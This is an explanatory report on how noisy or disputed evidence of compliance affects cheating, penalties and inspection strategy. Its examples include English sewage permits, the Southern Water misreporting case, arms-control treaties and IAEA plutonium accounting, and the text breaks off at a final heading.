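# Imperfect monitoring: how noisy and disputed evidence of compliance affects cheating, bargaining and enforcement

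## What an agreement needs from monitoring

Monitoring is imperfect when the parties to an agreement cannot directly see whether the others are keeping it. They rely instead on indirect evidence, such as test results, market prices or inspectors' reports, which is sometimes wrong or open to dispute. This happens with pollution permits, price-fixing cartels, employment, loans and arms-control treaties. Economists have studied it mainly through repeated games, which are mathematical models of parties who deal with each other again and again. Related research on inspection began with arms control in the 1960s and, as Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir recount in *Inspection games* (2002), later spread to auditing and environmental surveillance.

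### From act to response

Suppose a factory has promised to limit what it discharges into a river. Whether it complies affects the signal, meaning any observation whose probability depends on whether the party complied, such as a high reading in a water sample. Somebody judges from the signal whether the factory broke its promise, and somebody then responds with a fine, a lawsuit or a refusal to go on with the bargain. A factory that is tempted to cheat considers all these steps in advance, so a failure at any of them weakens its incentive to comply.

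The link between act and signal is often the easiest to break, because the party under observation may control it. Under the Environment Agency's *Site-specific quality numeric permit limits*, the rules for discharges into English rivers, sampling follows a schedule fixed in advance, and the Agency normally counts a sample as compliant if nothing is flowing on the day. This is reasonable for a small sewage works with little flow outside the morning and evening peaks, but it also gives the operator of a works that is breaching its limits a reason to stop the flow. Ofwat (2019), the economic regulator of water companies in England and Wales, found that employees of one company, Southern Water, had deliberately prevented sampling at its treatment works, and that senior managers took part. According to Utility Week's *Breakdown* of the case, staff made sure there was no effluent to sample, which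 automatically produced a compliant result.

Sewerage companies had taken over this sampling from the Agency in 2009, so Southern Water was collecting the evidence of its own compliance. For 2015–16 it published a compliance rate of 99.3% and called it the best in its history. The practice came to light only in November 2017, while the company was gathering material that Ofwat had requested. A parallel sampling programme under a European directive guarded against the same trick by requiring the company to sample on another date if there was no flow.

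Arms-control officials distinguish monitoring from verification. Edward Ifft, who was one of these officials at the US State Department, explains the distinction in *Witness for the Prosecution*. Monitoring is gathering data relevant to an obligation. Verification is the judgement governments make, at the political level, about whether a party is meeting that obligation. In everyday speech, people use "verification" for both. Inspection teams in the field may report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation", partly because the judgement may need information that nobody can collect at one site on one day.

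A laboratory measures the ammonia in a river sample, and the regulator decides whether the reading counts against the factory. The regulator can decide wrongly even if the measurement is perfectly accurate. The factory's operator may claim that frost or a power failure upset its treatment process, and it has 14 days to send the Environment Agency evidence. The Agency then has to decide whether to believe the claim.

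Even a correct judgement achieves little if nobody acts on it. In 2003 the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, reported North Korea's non-compliance to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. About two years later, when Ifft was writing, neither body had acted.

### Why a party cheats, and why it might not

Suppose now that the river has two factories, each of which needs clean water and has promised the other to limit its discharge. If both comply, each gets a benefit of 3 per period, which is the value of mutual compliance, π. If one cheats while the other complies, the cheater saves the cost of treatment and gets 4. The extra 1 is the gain from cheating, g, before any penalty. The victim gets, say, −1. If both cheat, each gets 0.

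| | Other factory complies | Other factory cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **You comply** | 3 | −1 |
| **You cheat** | 4 | 0 |

Each factory gets 1 more by cheating than by complying, whatever the other does. But if both cheat, each gets 0, whereas each would get 3 if both complied. This is a prisoner's dilemma. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no party gains by changing its own, and if the factories meet only once, the only equilibrium is for both to cheat.

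Repetition can change the answer, depending on how much the parties care about later periods. Economists measure this with a discount factor, δ, between 0 and 1, which may reflect interest rates or the chance that the relationship ends. If δ is 0.9, a benefit of 1 is worth 0.9 today if it arrives next period and 0.81 if it arrives the period after. A benefit of 1 in every period for ever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − δ) = 10. Mutual compliance for ever, at 3 per period, is worth 3 × 10 = 30.

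Suppose each factory follows the strategy "comply until the other cheats, then never comply again", and that, for now, each can see exactly what the other does. A factory that cheats gets 4 today and 0 in every later period, while one that keeps complying gets a total of 30 when δ is 0.9. For any δ, complying is at least as good as cheating if 3/(1 − δ) is at least 4, which means δ must be at least 0.25. So even two fairly impatient factories can keep this agreement without a court. They may still fail to, because permanent cheating by both is also an equilibrium.

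Wolitzky (2024), in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, lists three requirements for this kind of cooperation. The parties must be patient, they must have enough information for rewards and punishments to depend on what each of them actually did, and the punishments must be credible, meaning that the parties would carry them out when the time came. The calculation above assumed that the parties had enough information.

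### Putting numbers on a monitor

Two probabilities describe how well a monitor works. The false alarm probability, p, is the chance that a compliant party triggers a signal of violation. The hit probability, q, is the chance that a violating party triggers one. The likelihood ratio, ℓ, is q divided by p and measures how strongly a signal points to a violation. The penalty, F, is the loss a party suffers when the others respond to a signal. A violating party incurs F with probability q and a compliant party incurs it with probability p, so the penalty deters violations only to the extent that q exceeds p.

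Take two monitors for the factories' agreement, one weak and one better:

| | Symbol | Weak monitor | Better monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of mutual compliance, per period | π | 3 | 3 |
| Gain from cheating | g | 1 | 1 |
| False alarm probability | p | 5% | 2% |
| Hit probability | q | 25% | 80% |
| Likelihood ratio | ℓ | 5 | 40 |

The weak monitor misses three out of four violations and wrongly flags an honest factory once in twenty periods on average, so a signal is five times as likely after a violation as after compliance. The odds of guilt after a signal also depend on how common cheating was beforehand, so they are not necessarily five to one.

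These probabilities depend as much on the rule for interpreting the evidence as on the instrument, as English sewage permits show. For pollutants such as ammonia, the Environment Agency sets a concentration that the discharge must stay under at least 95% of the time. Samples cover only a few moments of the year, so a works that meets this standard will occasionally produce a sample over the limit. The Agency therefore uses a look-up table that tolerates one result over the limit in 4 to 7 samples over twelve months, two in 8 to 16 samples, and so on, rising to 25 results for daily sampling. Ofwat explains that, under this table, the Agency records a failure only when it can be 95% confident that the discharge was over the limit more than 5% of the time.

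A works that is over its limit exactly 5% of the time has the worst record that still complies. If it is sampled twelve times a year and the samples are independent, p is the chance of three or more bad samples, which is about 2%. If the Agency instead recorded a failure after any single bad sample, p would be 46%, and nearly half of such works would fail each year despite complying.

The tolerance also lets more violations go undetected. A works that is over its limit 20% of the time, four times the permitted share, fails under the look-up table in only 44% of years, compared with 93% under the strict rule. But a failure under the table is stronger evidence of a violation, with a likelihood ratio of about 23 rather than about 2. Which rule deters more depends on the size of the penalty and on how much harm comes from punishing an honest operator.

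### Noisy signals and disputed signals

The sewage samples are a noisy signal, meaning one that is sometimes wrong, but they leave little to dispute. Everyone can read the table, count the failures and work out beforehand roughly how often the count will mislead. The rules also limit the room for argument. An operator may plead unusual weather, but heavy rain alone does not qualify, because the Environment Agency expects a treatment system to cope with it. The Agency also makes no allowance for laboratory error in a single result, because errors tend to cancel out across a group of samples. An operator can still fail through bad luck, but it will have trouble disputing the Agency's interpretation of the failure.

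A disputed signal is one whose accuracy or meaning the parties disagree about, and it need not be noisy. Sewage spills into English rivers are an example. Combined sewers carry rainwater and sewage in the same pipe, and when they fill up they spill untreated sewage through overflows. In September 2023 the Office for Environmental Protection (OEP), a watchdog, announced that the environment ministry, the Environment Agency and Ofwat might all have broken the law in how they regulated these spills. According to edie's *Sewage spills*, the OEP's chief regulatory officer said the core of the issue was how each side interpreted the law. The OEP thought it allowed untreated discharges only in exceptional circumstances, such as unusually heavy rain.

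Local Government Lawyer's *Investigation highlights “possible failures” by Government to comply with environmental law* reported that the government disagreed with these initial interpretations. Both sides could accept the same record of a spill on a day of ordinary rain and still disagree about whether it was a violation, so a more accurate flow meter would not have helped them agree. In December 2024 the OEP concluded that all three bodies had failed to comply with the law. It later ended the investigation, citing significant progress, and published its detailed findings.

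Treaties in more than one language are prone to the same problem. Ifft recounts that many of the disputes over the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, arose from a slight difference in meaning between "debris" in the English text and "osadki" in the Russian. Both texts were equally authentic.

Some signals have both defects. A later treaty capped the power of underground nuclear tests. The seismic recordings were clear enough, but estimating explosive power from them was difficult, and the estimates led to accusations against the Soviet Union that, in Ifft's view, may not always have been warranted. The two defects have different remedies. More samples or a better instrument reduce noise, while a dispute over meaning calls for clearer terms or somebody with the authority to interpret them.

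### Who sees the signal, and who can prove it

Parties may also see different evidence. A public signal is one that all parties see and know that all have seen, such as a test result on an official website. A private signal is one that only one party sees, such as a test that a factory runs on its own stretch of the river and keeps to itself. In Wolitzky's example, firms in the same market each choose how much to produce and then all observe the market price. The price is a public signal of what the others did, though an imprecise one, because random changes in demand also affect it. If each firm instead sets its own price and sees only its own sales, low sales are a private signal. A rival may have secretly undercut the firm, or customers may have been scarce, and its rivals do not know that it has seen low sales. Cooperation is harder to sustain with private signals because the parties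 lack common information (Kandori 2001, *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*).

Even a signal that both parties have seen may be useless in court. Both factories may know who polluted the river, for example, though neither can prove it. *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts* (Watson 2021) reserves the word "verifiable" for information available to an outside enforcer. Verifiability in this sense concerns what a party can prove to a third party, whereas verification is the act of judging compliance.

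The kind of agreement that is possible depends on who can check compliance. *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) explains that a formal contract needs terms that a third party can check afterwards. A relational contract, an informal agreement that rests on the value of the future relationship, can depend on things that only the parties observe. The two often work together. Baker and colleagues mention a 1,700-page contract between General Motors and the United Auto Workers that still had important gaps, which informal agreements covered.

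What a court can verify also depends on who holds the evidence and whether they want to show it. *Evidence Disclosure and Verifiability* (Bull and Watson, 2000) uses the example of a debtor and a creditor. A cancelled cheque proves payment because it exists only if the debtor paid, whereas a friend's testimony proves nothing because the friend could give it either way.

Their argument also applies to the factory. Suppose a log sheet exists only if the factory has committed a violation, and the contract makes the factory pay compensation if the sheet reaches the court. If the factory has the only copy, it will never produce it. The parties can enforce the same payment by making the factory pay unless it produces a document that exists only when it has complied. The rule that Southern Water exploited was flawed because it counted a missing sample in favour of the company that did the sampling.

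### Who can respond

Watson divides enforcement into external enforcement, by courts and other authorities, and self-enforcement, which the parties carry out because it is in their interest. Most agreements use both.

A regulator is an external enforcer that can also demand information and set the rules of evidence, but the law limits its powers. Ofwat may fine a company at most 10% of the relevant turnover. It judged that 6.7%, about £37.7 million, was right for Southern Water, but cut the fine to £3 million because the company promised customers rebates and other redress. The total returned to customers was about £123 million, but £91.2 million of that represented performance penalties that the company had escaped by misreporting. The penalty for the deception itself, F in the notation above, was therefore closer to £37.7 million. Utility Week notes that Southern Water had already been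 fined £20.3 million in February 2008 for deliberately misreporting customer-service data. Despite that fine, it misreported again at a time when its own samples were unlikely to expose it.

Between states there is often no such authority. Under the bilateral nuclear treaties each side judged the other's compliance for itself, and Ifft notes that the decisions of the international inspection bodies, unlike those of the Security Council, do not bind member states. The remaining response is to stop cooperating. How much that hurts depends on the value of future cooperation. With δ = 0.9, each of the two factories loses 0.9 × 30 = 27 if mutual compliance ends from the next period onwards, far more than the 1 that a cheater gains. But if its neighbour is honest, a factory that relies on the weak monitor and stops cooperating at the first signal will lose that 27 after about twenty periods on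 average.

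## When a party gains from cheating

Ending cooperation for good is a drastic response to a bad reading, and many agreements instead impose a smaller penalty, such as a fine or the loss of a deposit. In the simplest version, the two factories deal with each other for only one period, and any factory that triggers a signal of violation pays a fixed penalty, F. The penalty must be large enough that a factory that cares only about its own payoff will still comply.

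### How large the penalty must be

A factory that complies triggers a signal with probability p, so it expects to lose pF. A factory that cheats gains g and triggers a signal with probability q, so it expects g − qF. Complying is at least as good as cheating when −pF ≥ g − qF, which rearranges to

(q − p)F ≥ g.

With the weak monitor, the gap between q and p is 0.20, so the penalty F must be at least 1/0.20 = 5. At that penalty, an honest factory expects to lose 0.25 (5% of 5). A factory that cheats gains 1 but expects 1.25 in penalties (25% of 5), so it also loses 0.25 on average. With the better monitor, the gap is 0.78, and a penalty of about 1.28 is enough.

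False alarms are unfair to honest factories, and they also weaken deterrence because they reduce the reward for complying. If the weak monitor never accused an honest factory, a penalty of 4 would be enough to deter cheating. A false alarm probability of 5% raises the required penalty to 5, the same effect as a fall in the hit probability from 25% to 20% with no false alarms. If a regulator overlooked false alarms and set the penalty at 4, cheating would be the better choice, since on average a cheat would break even and an honest factory would lose 0.2.

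According to Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), the standard result in the economics of law enforcement is that convicting an innocent person weakens deterrence as much as acquitting a guilty one. This result assumes that the party cares only about its average payoff. If the party also dislikes risk, false alarms weaken deterrence more than misses do, because the same penalty hurts an honest party more than one that has gained from cheating.

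The penalty needed to deter cheating depends on the gap between q and p, but evidence can be weak even when the gap is large. With twelve sewage samples a year, the strict rule, which fails a works after any single bad sample, has a gap of 47 percentage points, against 42 under the Environment Agency's look-up table. The strict rule would therefore deter with a slightly smaller fine, about 2.1 times the gain from cheating compared with 2.4 times under the table. But a works that only just complied would lose on average 97% of that gain each year under the strict rule and about 5% under the table.

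### Why the penalty cannot simply grow

As long as q exceeds p at all, some penalty satisfies the condition. If p were 5% and q only 6%, a penalty of 100 would be enough. The economist Gary Becker made the best-known case for large penalties in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an essay first published in 1968. He treated an offender as someone who compares the expected gain from an offence with the gain from other uses of their time. If only the expected fine matters, the state can halve the chance of conviction, double the fine and leave the number of offences unchanged. Since police and courts cost money and a fine only transfers it, the cheapest policy is then to catch very few offenders and impose enormous fines on them.

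Becker's model has no false alarms, so the fine must equal the gain from the offence divided by the chance of conviction. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham had already stated the principle that a less certain punishment should be more severe. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, credit the economist Ivan Png with the correction for mistakes. If innocent people are sometimes punished, the divisor should be the difference between the probabilities of punishment for the guilty and the innocent, q − p in this report's notation. Png returned to judicial error in a 1986 article, and A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell analysed it in 1989. Schwartz (1998) explains in *Legal Error* that, in this line of work, a person either obeys the law or breaks it, and mistakes in either direction make breaking it relatively more attractive.

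In practice several things limit the penalty. A company cannot pay more than it owns, and the law may set a much lower limit, as with Ofwat's cap of 10% of turnover. Becker pointed out that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very high, so raising F can lower q. Where the parties punish each other, the punisher may suffer too, as the factory that abandons the river agreement gives up its own clean water.

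The losses that honest parties bear set another limit. With the weak monitor and a penalty of 60, a compliant factory expects to lose 3 per period to mistaken penalties. That equals its entire gain from mutual compliance, so it would do just as well not to sign. Kaplow (2012) makes a similar point about law in general in *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*. The prospect of mistaken punishment discourages harmless activity as well as harmful activity, so lawmakers have to weigh deterring harm against discouraging harmless activity.

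Some evidence also suggests that offenders respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its severity. Becker reports two studies from the 1960s, by Smigel and by Ehrlich, that compared rates of seven serious crimes across US states. Crime was lower where either conviction was more likely or punishment was heavier, but the likelihood of conviction usually had the larger effect. Becker took this to mean that offenders, on balance, like risk. If so, the state loses deterrence when it reduces detection and makes punishment heavier to compensate. States differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment.

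### When nobody knows exactly where the line is

A factory usually decides how much to discharge, not simply whether to comply, and the rule may be no more precise than "reasonable care". Calfee and Craswell modelled a party that must act before it knows how much care a court will require. They found that this uncertainty can lead the party to take too little care or too much.

In an invented example, a factory that discharges x tonnes a year gets a benefit of 2x − x²/200, so the first tonne is worth almost 2 and each further tonne a little less. Each tonne does harm worth 1 downstream. Benefit minus harm is greatest at 100 tonnes. If a court decides that the factory discharged more than was reasonable, the factory pays for all the harm it did that year. The factory thinks the court's limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 80 and 120 tonnes.

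At 100 tonnes the factory gets a benefit of 150 and has an even chance of paying 100, so it keeps 100 on average. At 80 tonnes the benefit is only 128, but it pays nothing. The factory therefore chooses 80 and over-complies by a fifth, even though the court is as likely to be too lenient as too strict.

Calfee and Craswell's formula shows the two forces at work. Let L(x) be the total harm, R(x) the chance that the court finds against the factory, and L′ and R′ the amounts by which these rise with one more tonne. At the socially best level, one more tonne changes the factory's expected payoff by

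(1 − R)L′ − R′L.

The first term is the part of the extra harm that the factory expects to escape paying for, which encourages pollution. The second is the increased risk of having to pay for all the harm, which encourages caution. In the example the terms are 0.5 and 2.5, so the incentive for caution is much stronger. If only one case in ten reached court, the terms would be 0.95 and 0.25, and the factory would discharge 190 tonnes.

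The result also depends on what a party pays when it loses. Calfee and Craswell showed that over-compliance disappears if a violator pays only for the harm above the legal limit, because exceeding the limit slightly then costs little. Under that rule the factory in the example would discharge about 114 tonnes. Kahan and Grady argued that negligence law works this way. In Kahan's example, which Schwartz retells, a court wrongly decides that a cricket ground's ten-foot fence should have been eleven feet high. The ground should not have to pay for a ball that flew over at twenty feet, since an eleven-foot fence would not have stopped it either. Schwartz finds this persuasive in principle but suspects that courts often charge for all the harm when they cannot tell which part the violation caused. River pollution from several sources could easily be such a case.

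Noisy measurement has a similar effect to a vague rule. Calfee and Craswell cite work by the economist Peter Diamond, who assumed a known standard and random errors in measuring behaviour. Under these assumptions, a small improvement in behaviour also lowers the chance of liability. A sewage works that exceeded its limit 3% of the time instead of the permitted 5% would cut its yearly risk of failing the Environment Agency's test from about 2% to about 0.5%. An operator who dislikes risk has even more reason to stay well within the limit.

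It is unclear how much of this happens in real courts. Schwartz wrote in 1998 that there was no evidence on how often courts make such errors or how people respond to them, and that the theory had not yet produced useful predictions.

### An inspector who chooses when to look

The calculations above assume the monitor is used in every period, but someone usually has to decide whether to use it. If inspections happen in a fraction r of periods, the factory compares g with r(q − p)F. At a penalty of 5, the weak monitor only just deters cheating when the inspector uses it in every period, while the better one needs to be used in about 26% of periods.

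But inspections cost the inspector money, so they are worthwhile only if they are likely enough to find a violation. Suppose an inspection costs 1, always catches a violation, and never raises a false alarm, and that catching a violation saves the inspector 10 in damage. With g = 1 and F = 5, the payoffs are as follows, with the inspector's first in each cell.

| | Factory complies | Factory cheats |
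|---|---|---|
| **Inspector looks** | −1, 0 | −1, −4 |
| **Inspector stays away** | 0, 0 | −10, 1 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the factory always complied, the inspector would stop inspecting to save money. The factory would then start cheating, the inspector would start inspecting again, and the factory would go back to complying. The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which each side chooses at random, at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing.

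The inspection rate, r, has to make the factory indifferent between cheating and complying. The factory gains 1 by cheating but loses 5 if it is inspected, so 1 − 5r = 0 and r is 20%. The cheating rate, c, has to make the inspector indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting. An inspection costs 1 and saves 10 if there is a violation, so 10c = 1 and c is 10%.

If the inspection catches only half of violations, the factory's condition becomes 1 − 2.5r = 0 and the inspector's becomes 5c = 1, so the inspection rate and the cheating rate both double.

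| | Inspection catches half of violations | Inspection catches all violations |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection rate | 40% | 20% |
| Cheating rate | 20% | 10% |
| Violations caught per 100 periods | 4 | 2 |

By this logic, the better the verification technology, the less often countries will use it, a result that Wittman (1989) calls a paradox of information in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*. In both columns a cheat has a 20% chance of being penalized, but the better instrument achieves this with half as many visits. It also catches fewer violations because fewer occur, so anybody who rated the instruments by number of catches would prefer the worse one. O'Neill, in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, adds that a suspicious reading from a good system can be hard to interpret, because the reading is more reliable but the other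 side is less likely to have dared to cheat.

Wittman's result holds only if the instrument catches enough violations. In the example, if inspections catch fewer than one violation in ten, they save less than they cost, so the inspector never checks and the factory always cheats. Between one in ten and one in five, the inspector always checks, but the factory still always cheats because the expected penalty is below 1. Above one in five, the inspection rate falls as the instrument improves.

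Doubling the penalty F to 10 halves the inspection rate to 10% but leaves the cheating rate at 10%, because the cheating rate depends on the inspector's payoffs, which do not include the factory's penalty. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) gives the general formula, in which a player's mixing rate depends only on the other player's payoffs. Cheating in equilibrium falls only if inspections become cheaper or more accurate, or if the inspector cares more about violations. If an inspection cost 0.5 instead of 1, cheating would fall to 5%.

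The result depends on an inspector that inspects less as soon as cheating becomes rare, so fines can still deter cheating when inspection does not respond this way. The studies of US states that Becker cites found less crime where punishment was heavier, as one would expect if police budgets do not adjust so freely.

### Announcing the inspection rate in advance

In the mixed equilibrium, the inspector loses an average of 1 per period whether or not it inspects, and the factory's average gain from cheating is zero. The inspector can do better by announcing an inspection rate and sticking to it. If it announces 21%, the factory's expected payoff from cheating is 1 − 1.05 = −0.05, so it complies. With no violations, the inspector's only loss is the cost of inspections, which averages 0.21 per period.

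Game theorists call this inspector leadership. The mathematician Michael Maschler proposed it in 1966, and von Stengel extended it to games with many periods and several possible violations. The inspection rate is almost the same as before (slightly over 20%), and the factory is no worse off. The gain comes entirely from the factory's response. Von Stengel notes that only the inspector can lead this way, because a party with a legal duty to comply can hardly announce that it will violate.

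Commitment also restores the usual role of penalties, so a heavier penalty lowers the announced rate needed for compliance. With F at 10, a rate of 11% secures full compliance. A better instrument is still used less often; the one that catches half of violations needs an announced rate of 41%.

The inspector will be tempted to break its promise, because once the factory complies, each inspection costs 1 and finds nothing. If the factory suspects that inspections have stopped, it will go back to cheating, so it has to be able to check the inspection rate itself. Von Stengel describes a "roulette wheel", a random device with a probability that both sides can verify, and suggests that a treaty could fix the overall frequency of inspections and provide for public randomisation. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, assume that the inspector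 tells the other side its procedures beforehand, and they find that this leads to legal behaviour under reasonable assumptions even when false alarms are possible. A standing budget also helps, because an inspectorate that has already hired its staff saves little by not sending them out.

A commitment to monitor should specify how often samples are taken but not the dates. English sewage permits rightly set the number of samples a year, but they also fix the dates, so a treatment works can stop its flow on those days, as Southern Water's did.

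*Inspector Leadership* (1996), a chapter in a book on data verification, observes that inspected parties behave legally in the vast majority of cases. This is easier to explain if the inspector commits to an inspection strategy in advance than if the inspector does not, although parties may also comply for reasons unrelated to inspections.

Inspectors often have a fixed number of visits, so each visit they use weakens the threat of the rest. Suppose an inspector has one visit for two months, and the factory can see when the inspector comes. The factory wants to cheat once, with the same gain of 1 and penalty of 5. Under von Stengel's formula, the inspector comes in the first month with probability 1/6 and otherwise saves the visit for the second. After an early visit, the factory can cheat safely in the second month. If the inspector cannot commit to a plan, and a caught violation is half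 as bad for the inspector as a missed one, the factory cheats in the first month two times in three. If the inspector announces the 1/6 probability and the factory believes it, the factory complies while the visit is outstanding and cheats only if the inspector has already come, which happens one time in six.

It therefore helps if the factory does not know that a visit has taken place, and false alarms do further harm by revealing it. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, study an operator who decides when to start polluting a river during a fixed period, and an inspector with one secret test and a thorough check at the end. If the test raises a false alarm, the operator learns that the inspector has used it and starts polluting at once. By their formulas, when both sides play as well as they can, pollution goes undetected for 37% of the period with a perfect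 test, 45% with the better monitor's error rates and 78% with the weak monitor's.

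## Deciding whether the evidence justifies an accusation

Evidence of cheating usually varies in strength. A river sample can be slightly over the limit or far over it, and an inspector has to decide how strong the evidence must be to treat it as a sign of a violation. With a low threshold, the inspector catches more cheats but also accuses more honest parties. Nuclear inspectors face this choice when they check whether anyone has taken plutonium from a plant.

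### Missing plutonium

A plant that extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel holds it as liquid and powder, so inspectors cannot simply count it. Instead, the operator takes the measured stock at the start of a period, adds what came in, subtracts what went out, and compares the result with the measured stock at the end. The difference is called "material unaccounted for". It would be zero if measurements were perfect and there were no diversion (secret removal of material). In practice, even without diversion, the measured stock is nearly always slightly above or below the amount in the accounts.

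Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, describe the usual test. The inspector raises an alarm if the missing amount exceeds a threshold, which follows from the false alarm probability that the inspector will accept. Suppose the measurement error follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 3 kg, so that the figure for an honest plant falls within 3 kg of zero about two-thirds of the time. For a false alarm probability of 5%, the threshold has to be 1.645 standard deviations, or 4.9 kg. If somebody diverts 8 kg, the figure will centre on 8 kg instead of zero, and it will exceed the threshold with probability

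q = Φ(8/σ − 1.645),

where σ is the standard deviation and Φ(z) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity falls below a point z standard deviations above its average. With an error of 3 kg, q is about 85%. With an error of 6 kg, the threshold rises to 9.9 kg, which is more than the amount diverted, and q falls to 38%.

| False alarm probability | Threshold, 3 kg error | Hit probability, 3 kg error | Threshold, 6 kg error | Hit probability, 6 kg error |
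|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5 kg | 97% | 5.0 kg | 69% |
| 10% | 3.8 kg | 92% | 7.7 kg | 52% |
| 5% | 4.9 kg | 85% | 9.9 kg | 38% |
| 1% | 7.0 kg | 63% | 14.0 kg | 16% |

### Why one detection rate is not enough

Each row of the table gives one point on a graph with false alarms along the bottom and hits up the side. Joining the points for one level of error produces what O'Neill calls an identification curve, and what engineers and doctors call a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It starts at the bottom left, where the inspector never accuses, and ends at the top right, where the inspector always does. A worthless monitor flags honest and dishonest parties equally often, so its curve is a straight diagonal line. A perfect monitor's curve runs straight up the left side and then across the top.

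The monitor determines the curve, and the inspector chooses a point on it by setting a threshold. Failing a sewage works after one bad result in twelve samples and failing it after three are two points on the same curve. One monitor is clearly better than another only if its curve is higher everywhere. Then, for any threshold the inspector used with the worse monitor, the better one has a threshold that gives more hits and fewer false alarms.

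A detection rate alone doesn't show how often an inspector would raise false alarms. O'Neill recounts that in 1979 US Defense Secretary Harold Brown described a scale on which American intelligence agencies rated verification as "high confidence" if it would detect a violation at least 90% of the time. Both plutonium balances could earn that rating, but the inspector would have to accept false alarms 8% of the time with the 3 kg error and 48% of the time with the 6 kg error. An inspector who accused on any evidence would never miss a violation, but the false accusations would cause the treaty to collapse.

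The slope of the curve at any point is the likelihood ratio of evidence that only just reaches the threshold. With the 3 kg error, a figure above 4.9 kg is 17 times as likely after a diversion of 8 kg as without one. But the ratio is only 2.3 for a figure of exactly 4.9 kg, compared with 14 for 7 kg and about 200 for 10 kg. An inspector who reports only that the alarm went off leaves out most of this information.

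Higher readings are not always stronger evidence of a violation. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) analyzes a case in which violators' readings are higher on average and twice as variable, so very low readings also point to a violation. A reading three standard deviations below the compliant average is about six times as likely if the party is violating as if it is complying. At any given false alarm probability, a test that accuses only after high readings catches fewer violators than one that accuses when this likelihood ratio is high.

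### What the IAEA aims for

The 8 kg in the example is what the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls a "significant quantity" of plutonium, roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that somebody could make a bomb. The 2022 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary* gives the significant quantity of uranium-235 as 25 kg in highly enriched uranium and 75 kg in less enriched uranium. Inspectors at a plant aim to be able to conclude that nobody has diverted a significant quantity or more.

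The glossary gives an expected error of about 1% of the plutonium at a reprocessing plant. A 3 kg error therefore corresponds to a balance of about 300 kg, and a plant that handled 8 tonnes in one period would have an error of 80 kg, ten times the amount the inspectors are looking for. The IAEA acknowledges that accounts alone are unlikely to reveal a diversion from a very large plant. Poor measurements can also hide a diversion, as can false waste entries that bring the missing amount down to a convenient figure.

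The IAEA's 2001 edition gives the usual false alarm probability as 5% or less, while the 2022 edition uses 1% as its example. Moving from 5% to 1% lowers the chance of catching the 8 kg diversion from 85% to 63%. But inspectors have to investigate every alarm, and a 5% rate would produce about five false alarms across a hundred honest balances. An inspector who cared only about deterrence, with a fixed penalty, would instead lower the threshold to 4 kg, where the gap between the probability of detecting the diversion and the probability of a false alarm is widest (91% against 9%).

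The glossary also lists detection levels of 20%, 50% and 90%, but these apply to sampling. To find how many of N containers to check, inspectors use

n = N(1 − β^(1/D)),

where β is the acceptable chance of missing the diversion and D is the number of containers that the diverter would have to empty. If a store has 100 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each, the diverter has to empty four to get 8 kg. Inspectors must then check 6 containers for a 20% chance of picking at least one empty one, 16 for a 50% chance and 44 for a 90% chance. A diverter could instead take 80 g from every container. Any sample would then include containers with plutonium missing, but only a precise measurement would show a loss of 4%.

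Diverters can also spread the removal over time. Suppose a diverter has two accounting periods in which to take the 8 kg, each with an independent error of 3 kg, and the inspector accepts a 5% overall chance of a false alarm. If the inspector tests each period separately, the chance of detection is 77% when the diverter takes everything in one period but only 46% when the diverter takes 4 kg in each. If the inspector adds the two balances and tests the total, the chance is 60% however the diverter divides the removal. Avenhaus and Zamir show that testing the total is the inspector's best strategy against an operator who fixes the plan in advance, if the timing of detection does not matter.

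Timing does matter for plutonium, because a state with everything else ready could, by the IAEA's estimate, turn plutonium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days and pure plutonium compounds in one to three weeks. The IAEA's 2001 goals were therefore to detect a sudden diversion within a month for separated plutonium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. Longer limits could apply in states where inspectors had found no sign of undeclared activity. The IAEA now writes a customised approach for each state, with its own performance targets.

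### Same evidence, opposite verdicts

Two honest people can look at the same balance and disagree about whether to accuse. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, explains why. If c is the probability that an observer gave to a violation beforehand and b is the probability afterwards, then

b/(1 − b) = ℓ × c/(1 − c).

The likelihood ratio, ℓ, comes from the monitor, and c comes from everything else that the observer knows about the other side.

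Suppose the balance shows 7 kg missing, which makes ℓ about 14 for a diversion of 8 kg. An observer who initially put the chance of a diversion at 2% should now put it at 23%, and one who started at 30% should now put it at 86%. If both think an accusation is justified when guilt is more likely than not, they reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake. O'Neill stresses that such prior beliefs need not be prejudice, since they may rest on real experience of the other side's aims and political culture. A second, independent balance that also showed 7 kg missing would bring the two observers to 81% and 99%. They converge because they agree on ℓ. If they disagree about what the signal means, more evidence may not help.

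The decision also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If a false accusation does the observer harm M₁ and a missed violation does harm M₂, accusing is worthwhile once b exceeds M₁/(M₁ + M₂). The break-even belief is 50% when the two mistakes are equally bad, but 9% when a missed violation is ten times as bad, in which case both observers should accuse after the first balance. People who seem to disagree about the evidence may instead disagree about how bad each mistake would be.

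### A better test can leave more doubt

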